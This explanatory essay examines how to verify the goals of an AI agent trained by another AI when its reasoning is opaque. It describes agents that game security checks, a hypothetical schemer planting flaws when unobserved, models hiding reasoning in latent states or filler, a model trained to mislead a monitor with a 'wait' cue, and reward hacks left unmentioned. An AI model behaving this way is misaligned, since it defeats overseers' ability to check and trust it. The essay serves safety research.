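# Verifying the goals of an AI trained by another AI when its reasoning cannot be read

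## What has to be verified when one AI trains another

AI systems now do part of the work of building other AI systems. When one system chooses the data, rewards or training method used to produce another, the first is the creator and the second is the created agent, which may well be more capable than its creator. The intended goal is what the people responsible for both systems want the created agent to pursue, and they have to pass it on through the creator. Verification here means collecting enough evidence to justify believing that the created agent pursues that goal. It is hardest when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning by reading what it writes (opaque reasoning) or interpret what goes on inside it.

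*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the idea of AI improving AI to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who in 1964 expected the first machine smarter than people to set off an "intelligence explosion". The usual term today is recursive self-improvement, but AI companies do not agree on what it covers. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some use it for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the whole job autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the article's reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the looser definition. The verification problem arises before full autonomy, as soon as an AI system has enough influence over training to shape what another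 system ends up pursuing, as when researchers had one Claude model align a stronger one.

### What a creator does

A language model is a mathematical function whose weights, often many billions of numbers, determine which output follows from which input. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

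No one inserts a goal directly into the agent during training. A creator can put a written statement of the intended goal into the training data, but it adjusts the weights as any other text does, with effects that depend on the rest of the training. "Goal" is shorthand for whatever the agent's behaviour tends towards across many situations, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it explicitly.

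Suppose a software company asks a creator to train a stronger coding agent that writes secure software. The creator writes the training data, consisting of programming tasks with sample solutions. It sets the rewards so that a program earns a point if it does what the task asks and passes a set of security checks. These might be a scanner for known kinds of flaw, a set of simulated attacks, and the creator's own reading of the code. The creator then runs the training, deciding when to stop and which version to keep. Finally, it grades the result on new tasks and reports to the company. If the creator does not know about a kind of flaw, the sample solutions, the reward and the final grade will all fail to account for it.

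### How much of the work AI systems now do

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own operations up to May 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects that this figure is also somewhat high.

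Anthropic repeats a test with each new model that is closer to a creator's job than writing ordinary code. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without failing the correctness checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about fifty-two-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the number itself. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the measured gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had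 chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The main result, as reported in Huamani (2026), *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, was that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Anthropic defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people still supervise. About 90% of the work met a weaker standard, in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. By then, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

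The company reported these figures about itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check in November after eleven weeks of work, titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it. The benchmark index behind this estimate grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It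 also reported that AI was not yet producing major advances entirely on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take something like ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment her estimate builds on. Progress in capabilities comes from training compute and better algorithms, and METR had ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the speedup. The algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their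 product. With compute growing as before, labour then has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra reaches her figure of about ten by also allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The result depends on METR's central estimate that the pace has doubled, and a speedup of 1.3 would imply a far smaller increase in labour.

Outsiders cannot determine which end of the range is right, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It seems fairly safe to say that AI systems do a large and growing share of the work, mostly under supervision, and do it best where someone else has fixed the measure of success. They are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon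 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a problem for an AI that creates another, since part of its job is to devise good tests of the agent it creates.

### Two links where a fault can enter

The intended goal travels in two steps. People pass it to the creator, and the creator passes it to the created agent.

Things can go wrong between the people and the creator in ordinary ways. The software company may ask for "no findings from the security scanner" when it cares about customers' data, or it may ask for the right thing and the creator may interpret it too narrowly. The creator might also have picked up an unwanted aim in its own training that affects the data it writes. A different problem arises between the creator and the created agent. Even if the creator understands the company perfectly, it can convey that understanding only through examples and scores,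 and many different goals can fit the same examples and scores.

An AI creator can accurately pass on the goal it was given and still produce an unsafe agent, if that goal was wrong. Suppose a company asks for code that triggers no warnings from a security scanner, and the creator trains an agent that reliably avoids warnings. The agent has learned what the creator intended, but the software is still unsafe. The remedy depends on where the fault arose. The company can quickly reword a bad request, but if the reward favoured the wrong goal, the agent has to be trained again. Users see only insecure programs, which look much the same in either case. Vetting the creator thoroughly is not enough, because a sound creator with poor checks can produce an unsound agent.

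In Anthropic's research experiment, people kept firm control of the first step because they wrote the rubric. At the company more generally, their control of the second step is weakening. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that models write so much of the code. It also describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

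### Four questions that are easy to run together

Verifying an agent trained by another AI involves four questions: whether it is capable, whether it understands the goal, whether it pursues the goal, and whether anyone can show that it does. People often treat a good answer to one of these as an answer to the rest.

A coding agent is capable if it could write secure software when it tried. It understands the goal if it knows what "secure" means to the company, including in cases the instructions never mention. An agent can have the skill without the understanding. For example, it might encrypt everything flawlessly but print customers' addresses in a log file because nobody told it that addresses count as private. An agent can also have both without pursuing the goal. Such an agent explains secure design very well when asked, then writes whatever passes the checks. A good explanation is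 therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal, because an agent that wanted to fool its creator would need to understand the intended goal just as well as an honest one to know what to imitate.

Whether anyone can show that the agent pursues the goal depends on the evidence people have, and the agent may pursue the goal even when that evidence is missing. If the coding agent is entirely devoted to security but the company has no good grounds for saying so, the company has not verified the agent's goal.

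Failures are also ambiguous. An agent that writes an insecure program may have lacked the skill, misread the goal, or not cared. A successful program rules out less than it seems to, and the coding example shows fairly precisely why.

### Two goals with the same behaviour

Let *s(p)* be 1 if a program *p* is secure and 0 if it is not, and let *c(p)* be 1 if *p* passes the creator's checks and 0 if it fails them. The company wants *s*, but training rewards *c* because that is what the creator can compute. Suppose one agent aims at *s* and an equally skilled agent aims at *c*. Wherever the checks are right, *s* and *c* agree, so both agents earn the same reward and no number of such tasks can distinguish them.

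The checks can be wrong in two ways. When they flag a secure program, the agent that aims at security loses a point, while an agent that aims only to pass the checks rewrites the harmless code until the scanner stops flagging it. When they pass an insecure program, the agent that aims at security does extra work for no extra reward. Neither error favours the agent the company wants, almost by definition, since an agent that aims at the reward scores at least as well as any other agent of equal skill. Training may still produce the agent the company wants, because it finds something that scores well, which need not be the best possible scorer. A model that has read a great deal of human writing about security may come to aim at security itself, but the scores cannot show whether it has.

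Suppose a clinic's patients read their test results on a website, and each result has a number in its web address. A careless program checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the result belongs to them, so a patient who changes one digit can see a stranger's diagnosis. If the creator's simulated attacks include changing the digit, an agent that aims at security and an agent that aims only to pass those attacks will both write the missing check. Otherwise, only the agent that aims at security has any reason to write it. The two agents were indistinguishable before this task, and they remain so in the creator's records because both programs passed.

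Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website and missed the rest. The reviewer would presumably do better on ordinary mistakes, since skilled engineers had already let every one of these bugs through. But these bugs were accidents, whereas training a coding agent for a long time against a fixed set of checks steadily pushes it towards programs that the checks wrongly accept. If the agent is stronger than its creator, it may also write flaws that the creator would not recognise on reading them.

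An agent like this need not be hiding anything. It may have a habit of satisfying checks and describe that habit freely when asked. Scheming is a narrower and worse case, in which the agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. A scheming coding agent might write flawless programs whenever it judged that its creator was looking, and put deliberate weaknesses only in software already in use. Adding the digit-changing attack to the checks exposes the fault in the check-passing agent, but the schemer would pass that test too if it could tell it was a test.

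An agent's behaviour and its internals can both provide evidence of its goal. A behavioural, or black-box, test uses only what the system does with given inputs, such as the program it writes for a task. A white-box method examines or alters the system's weights or internal activity. If two agents with different goals would ever act differently on the same input, their weights must differ somewhere, so a white-box method could in principle tell them apart before the checks miss anything. But someone would have to know which internal differences correspond to which goal. Without that knowledge, the company has to find tasks on which the two goals call for different programs and recognise the difference when the creator's own checks miss it.

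## What it means for an AI's reasoning to be opaque

The company that wants a secure coding agent would find the agent easier to verify if it wrote down its reasons. An agent that leaves out a security check because the creator's tests don't cover it might write down that reason where somebody could read it. Most leading models write at length while they work towards an answer, and this text is called their chain of thought. Reasoning is opaque to a reader when it affects what the system does but the reader cannot follow it in the text the system produces. Opacity depends on the reader, because a security engineer may follow a passage that means nothing to the company's lawyers. It can also vary between decisions by the same agent, which might explain its choice of database but write nothing that accounts for the missing check.

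An AI's reasoning can be opaque in four ways. The agent may settle on the insecure design while computing its first word, and so never write the reasoning down. It may write reasoning that did not lead to its answer, such as a paragraph about loading speed when the real cause was the gap in the tests. Researchers call such text unfaithful. An agent with a different architecture may use latent reasoning, passing lists of numbers from one step to the next where other models would write words. Or the agent may write everything down honestly, but in a text too long or too difficult for the reader to check. A more expert reader helps only with difficult text, because in the first three cases the reasoning isn't in the text.

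### How far a model gets between words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each one by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so when a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack can hold, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text for the next pass to use.

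In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for reading models' reasoning. They argue that on hard enough tasks, a Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all leading models) must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. Models must write on these tasks because of their architecture, but people can understand the writing only because models learn from human text, and further training can change that.

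*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures the most step-by-step work a system can do without producing anything readable. It treats the whole computation as a circuit in which some nodes are readable, such as those that hold written tokens. For each readable node *u*, Depth(*u*) is the number of successive operations on the longest path to *u* from an input or another readable node, with no readable nodes in between. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(*u*) in the circuit. It measures only capacity, so a model with a low depth can still write misleading text.

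Opaque serial depth also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and repeatedly revises the whole block. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are readable. If they are not, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

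### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

In an ordinary language model, each forward pass ends in a hidden state *h*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model converts *h* into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token *x*. It then looks up the embedding *e(x)*, a fixed list of numbers that represents that token, and feeds it into the first layer for the next pass.

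Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built COCONUT, a model that skips choosing a token and feeds *h* itself back in where an ordinary model would use *e(x)*. A special marker switches the model into this latent mode, and another switches it back to writing. One token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits of information, whereas *h* carries far more, and no reader sees any of it. Since the model doesn't have to choose a word, one state can also represent several options at once. In one logic puzzle, the most probable next step after one latent state had a probability of 0.33, but after two states the model put 0.87 on a path that ran through a different option.

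Training began with ordinary written solutions. The researchers then replaced the first step of each solution with latent states, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so nothing in training required the latent states to encode the deleted sentences.

The COCONUT experiments used GPT-2, a small and old model. On school maths problems, COCONUT got 34.1% right, against 42.9% for the same model with written reasoning and 16.5% with none. On logic puzzles that require planning, it beat written reasoning by 97.0% to 77.5%. The latent states explain little of that gain, though, because a model trained the same way with meaningless pause tokens in their place scored 96.6%. On the maths problems, the pause tokens reached only 24.1%, so the latent states did help there.

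### Computation behind meaningless text

Ordinary models also do work that they never write down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as four-digit multiplication and nested arithmetic, and made them answer immediately. In the test condition, they put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any particular question.

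Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied correctly 71.8% of the time without writing out any working. Filler raised this to 81.8%, and raised its accuracy on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%. Several other models gained nothing from filler, and the kind that helped one model often did not help another.

The researchers then told Opus 4.5 to silently apply a rule and answer "N/A" whenever the true product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder rules, which used remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

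This is very different from a concealed goal. The system prompt stated the rule explicitly, and the model could apply it without finishing the multiplication, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. It is also unclear whether filler helps by allowing the model to do more computation. In Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, some of the benefit remained when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using the question.

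They also trained Qwen3-235B to answer correctly while its written reasoning misled another model. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait", and then argue for a wrong one, using "wait" as a private cue to return to the earlier answer. A creator that read this text could reach the wrong conclusion even though every sentence is in plain English. They also tried to make the model hide its work on one question inside its reasoning about another, but every attempt failed because the model found easier ways to earn the reward.

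### Whether a monitor needs the text

If a model stops writing its reasoning, some signs of what drove its answer may survive elsewhere. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) measured how much survives in four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two reasoned latently after training with the CODI and SIM-CoT methods.

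The researchers asked the model each question twice, once without a hint and once with a correct one, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when shown the hint. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the run with the hint alone. Since some versions of the model hardly used hints at first, the researchers trained all of them to do so.

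In maths, the written reasoning often revealed when the model had relied on the hint. The final answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of those cases and in 4% of the others. On questions of everyday knowledge, the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 7% of the others. The model could write plausible support for almost any option on these questions, so its reasoning revealed less.

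The scores below are for question sets that the monitors were not trained on. Each score is the probability that the monitor ranks a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the monitor reads | Maths | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CODI's answer only | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| CODI's latent states, converted to text | 0.83 | 0.63 |
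| CODI's internal activity | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Internal activity of the model that writes its reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Ferreira and his co-authors conclude that the task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether reasoning is written or latent. That seems right for their setup, but every monitor in the table learned from examples of hint reliance, which the researchers could label because they knew what they were looking for. Someone checking an agent for an unknown goal has no such labels, and may have no access to its internals either. The only language-model monitor that needed no labels was an off-the-shelf model that read the written reasoning and judged whether the hint had mattered. It scored 0.87 on the maths questions, but it couldn't be used when the model reasoned latently, because there was no written reasoning to judge.

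### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers should try to preserve readable chains of thought. The most severe harms probably require planning, and long plans have to pass through the chain of thought, where a monitor has a chance of catching them. Models also tend to write down reasoning when they don't need to, and some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their rewards. Such text can reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

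The group concedes that some dangerous acts need little reasoning and that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of a plan, so innocent-looking text is weak evidence of safety. It asks developers to measure how well monitors work, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It does not propose an absolute rule against training a model directly on its reasoning, because such training might turn out to make the model safer.

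Long reasoning is expensive, so developers reward models for keeping it short, which can make it less readable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open-weight OpenAI model this way and had another model grade its reasoning from 0 to 4. The grade combines coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) with legibility (whether an unaided person can understand it). On hard science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training that rewarded reasoning for making the output more predictable recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length.

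Grading the reasoning itself seems to be more damaging. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that did this. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers can also grade reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models.

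General progress in AI also tends to make reasoning more opaque. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better can do more without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over how its reasoning text looks. Earlier, in March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* had described models' limited control as reassuring. The result on model-generated data is a concern when the creator is an AI, because AI creators write much of the data they use to train other models.

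A model's architecture may also make its reasoning harder to read. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a news report that OpenAI's Astra sends information through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even so, Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that it is less monitorable than earlier models. In its own pre-release tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found a wider trend, with several of the properties that make systems monitorable weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

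### When the creator can read what people cannot

Suppose the created agent reasons in invented symbols that its creator has learned to follow. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a definition under which any small, discrete token counts as readable, even if it belongs to no human language. Under that definition, the agent would score as well as one that writes English, while COCONUT would score badly. But the agent would fail the legibility standard of Anwar and colleagues, because no unaided person could understand its reasoning.

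Whether the agent's reasoning counts as readable or opaque depends on who is trying to read it. The creator can read it and use it to check the agent, while the company has only the creator's account of it. The company can rely on that account only as far as it has reason to trust the creator.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate opaque reasoning into readable text. The company could test a translation without understanding the symbols. If a passage supposedly means "the tests do not cover this", deleting it should change the program the agent writes. A translation is wrong if it repeatedly fails to predict the effects of such edits.

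### When an honest explanation leaves something out

Now suppose the agent writes in plain English that it chose a simple login check because it is quick to build and passes every test. This is true, but the agent leaves out that it would have added the missing ownership check if the tests had covered it. The part of its reasoning that bears on its goal is therefore still opaque. Anwar and his co-authors score a text by the geometric mean of its coverage and legibility, so a perfectly legible text with a coverage of 1 gets √(1 × 4) = 2 out of 4.

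An account of the agent's reasoning can't be expected to cover everything, since producing even a single token takes billions of operations. The company needs it to include whatever would change its judgment of the agent's goal. The company can look for a particular omission as Ferreira's group did, by changing the suspected factor and running the task again. If the agent adds the ownership check only when it is told that the tests cover it, the tests were part of the reason. But this method requires someone to suspect the tests first.

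### What evidence is left

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If nobody can read the model's reasoning or interpret its internals, all three have to rely on its behaviour, the records of its training and its answers to questions.

Behaviour is the most direct evidence, and comparing two runs of the same task works regardless of how the agent reasons. But this evidence covers only the situations that someone has tried, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may act differently than it otherwise would.

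Training records include the data, the rewards and earlier versions of the agent. If the creator's simulated attacks never changed the digit in a patient's web address, the records show that the reward did not favour the ownership check, but they cannot show what the agent learned instead. The company should also keep its own log of the training rather than rely on the creator's summary.

An agent's answers to questions are weak evidence of its goal on their own, but they are useful when they include a claim that can be checked. If the agent says it always verifies who owns a record, one program without that check proves the claim false.

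## Trusting an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

However many good programs an agent has written, they can't prove that it always checks who owns a record, because it has yet to write most of the programs its users will depend on. A creator deciding whether to release a more capable successor has the same problem, and can't solve it by predicting what the successor will do. If the creator could predict a smarter agent's every action, it could take those actions itself and would already be as smart. This is the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

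Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against him, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This justified an abstract belief, covering all its moves, that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. Someone who had only watched Deep Blue win practice games would have had weaker grounds for that belief, since a machine built to throw the deciding game could have had the same record.

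Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning reliably and abstractly about a smarter successor. They argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, does not allow for such reasoning. To value building a successor, the standard calculation works out what the successor would do in every situation it might meet, which the less intelligent creator cannot predict. They therefore review work on agents that use formal proofs. They think it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs, but see no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

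### Approving a successor with a general proof

Much of that work began with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). A tiling agent is one whose decision procedure approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The creator reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is the usual example. The creator takes an action, including building a successor, only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.

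Because of the Vingean principle, the proof has to establish a general statement rather than check a list of the successor's actions one by one. The statement is that for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe. This includes actions the creator has never thought of.

To prove such a statement, the creator looks at how the successor decides. Suppose the successor's design lets it act only after it finds a valid proof in T that the action is safe. The creator can confirm this by reading the design, and then seems to need only one more premise, that whatever T proves is true. Most mathematicians would readily accept this premise for Peano arithmetic, but an agent that reasons in T cannot prove it for T.

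### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for the statement, written in the language of T, that T has a proof of φ. The missing premise is then □φ → φ, for every statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this a theory like T can prove:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

T can therefore prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. A technique due to Kurt Gödel guarantees that for any φ there is an L which T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L says "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of these lines in turn:

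1. □L → □(□L → φ), because L implies □L → φ, and T can prove that it does.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), because anyone with proofs of an implication and of its first half can join them into a proof of the second half.
3. □L → □□L, because T can verify any proof of L.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, because lines 1 to 6 amount to a proof of L.
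8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Setting φ to a falsehood such as 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, notes from a 2015 research workshop, gives an everyday version of the problem. An agent with limited memory proves a difficult statement and writes the statement in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it once had a proof. It still can't conclude that the statement is true, and has to find the proof again.

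### Why a creator cannot endorse its equal

Safe(*a*) means that action *a* is safe. From the successor's design, the creator proves that for every *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then □Safe(*a*). To approve the successor, it needs the same statement without the □. The natural way to remove the □ is to prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every *a*. But by Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves Safe(*a*) for every *a*, including the action of publishing every patient's diagnosis. If T is sound, it cannot prove that this unsafe action is safe, so the creator cannot prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every *a*.

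The creator could still use the premise for a particular action if it first proved independently that the action was safe, but then it would be doing the successor's work in advance. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, limits what the creator can show about the successor, which may still be safe.

A creator that uses T cannot vouch for a successor that uses a stronger theory either. A stronger theory proves everything T proves, so a creator that could vouch for the stronger theory could also vouch for T, which Löb's theorem rules out. A creator can vouch in this way only for a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own.

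### Chains of theories

Suppose each creator accepts that restriction. Let T₀ be a base theory, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A creator that reasons in T₅ can endorse a successor that acts on proofs in T₄, which can endorse one that uses T₃, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which cannot endorse any successor. Starting with a higher theory makes the chain longer, but it still ends. Even if logicians extend the sequence of theories past every finite number, any descending path through it ends after finitely many steps.

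Each step down also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that sprouts new branches after each cut. For any particular height of tree, Peano arithmetic proves that the player eventually wins, but it can't prove this for all heights at once, while the next theory up can. This loss might never affect an agent that writes websites, but it is an odd one for a creator to accept when its aim is a more capable successor.

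Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes two constructions that avoid running out of theories. The first, Marcello's waterfall, is an endless sequence of equally strong theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each Uₙ has an axiom saying that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can verify this proviso for any given *n* by calculation, but none of the theories can prove it for all *n* at once, which blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. U₀ also proves that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematicians believe.

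The waterfall also leads to what *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's goal is to get a security flaw fixed at some point. It proves that its successor will get the flaw fixed, so it puts off the job. Every later agent reasons the same way, and the flaw is never fixed. A modified waterfall avoids the paradox, but in both versions the agent has to rewrite itself at every step to remain trustworthy to its earlier self.

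The second construction, model polymorphism, adds a symbol *k* for a whole number whose size the axioms don't specify. If *k* is above zero, a new axiom lets an agent go from "the theory proves φ" to φ with *k* replaced by *k* − 1. So if a successor proves that an action is safe for the next *k* steps, its creator can conclude that the action is safe for the next *k* − 1. No agent in the chain can tell how large *k* is, but people outside it can see that the theory stays consistent for any size of *k*, so they can make the chain as long as they like.

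Model polymorphism also escapes the procrastination paradox, but it provides only partial trust. Suppose an agent watches an exact copy of itself settle a hard decision in the same circumstances. Copying that decision would save time, but the agent can't do so because it has grounds to rely on copies only for later decisions, not for the present one.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019, which shows that the theorem mostly still matters for real agents, even though they don't have time to search through proofs of any length. Let φₖ be a statement that depends on a number *k*. Suppose the theory proves, for all *k* above some value, that if φₖ has a proof at most *k* symbols long, then φₖ is true. Then for every large enough *k*, φₖ has such a proof.

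*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this to programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most *k* that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When a program meets a copy of itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate, so the condition of the theorem holds. For large enough *k*, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The paper also closes a gap in the argument by showing that the work needed to verify a proof inside the theory can grow polynomially with the proof's length. Critch had assumed that it grows only in proportion to the length.

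The effect is welcome in the game, but for a creator it is the Löbian obstacle again, because a short general proof that short safety proofs are reliable would yield short safety proofs for anything.

Alternatively, for one fixed limit on proof length, the creator can check every possible proof up to that limit and confirm that each valid one reaches a true conclusion. With only two symbols and a limit of 300, there are about 10⁹⁰ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The creator would also have to work out beforehand everything the successor could ever justify doing.

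### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall in *Understanding Trust*. A creator that accepts being 99% sure might therefore avoid the obstacle, but it first needs a way to assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning, which ordinary probability theory does not supply. As an early answer, described in Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined a "reflective oracle" that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. But an agent with such an oracle could foresee its successor's actions in detail, so the idea sidesteps the Vingean principle. It also doesn't seem physically feasible.

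*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more realistic approach. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. The probabilities behave like market prices, and by definition no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount.

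Trust in one's future self follows from this condition. Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's probability for φ on day *n*, let Eₙ be its expectation on that day, and let *f*(*n*) be some later day. Then, with an error that vanishes as *n* grows,

Pₙ(φ) ≈ Eₙ[P*f*(*n*)(φ)].

If the inductor expected its own price for φ to rise, a trader could keep profiting by buying now and selling later, so today's price already includes the expected rise. A stronger result, closer to □φ → φ, is that the inductor's present probability for φ is at least about *p*, given that its later probability for φ will be above *p*. If it learned that a month of further computation would leave it 90% sure that a program is secure, it would already be about 90% sure, without knowing what it was going to compute.

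*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains that the inductor's access to its later probabilities must be slightly imprecise. If that access were exact, the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below *p*" would produce a contradiction.

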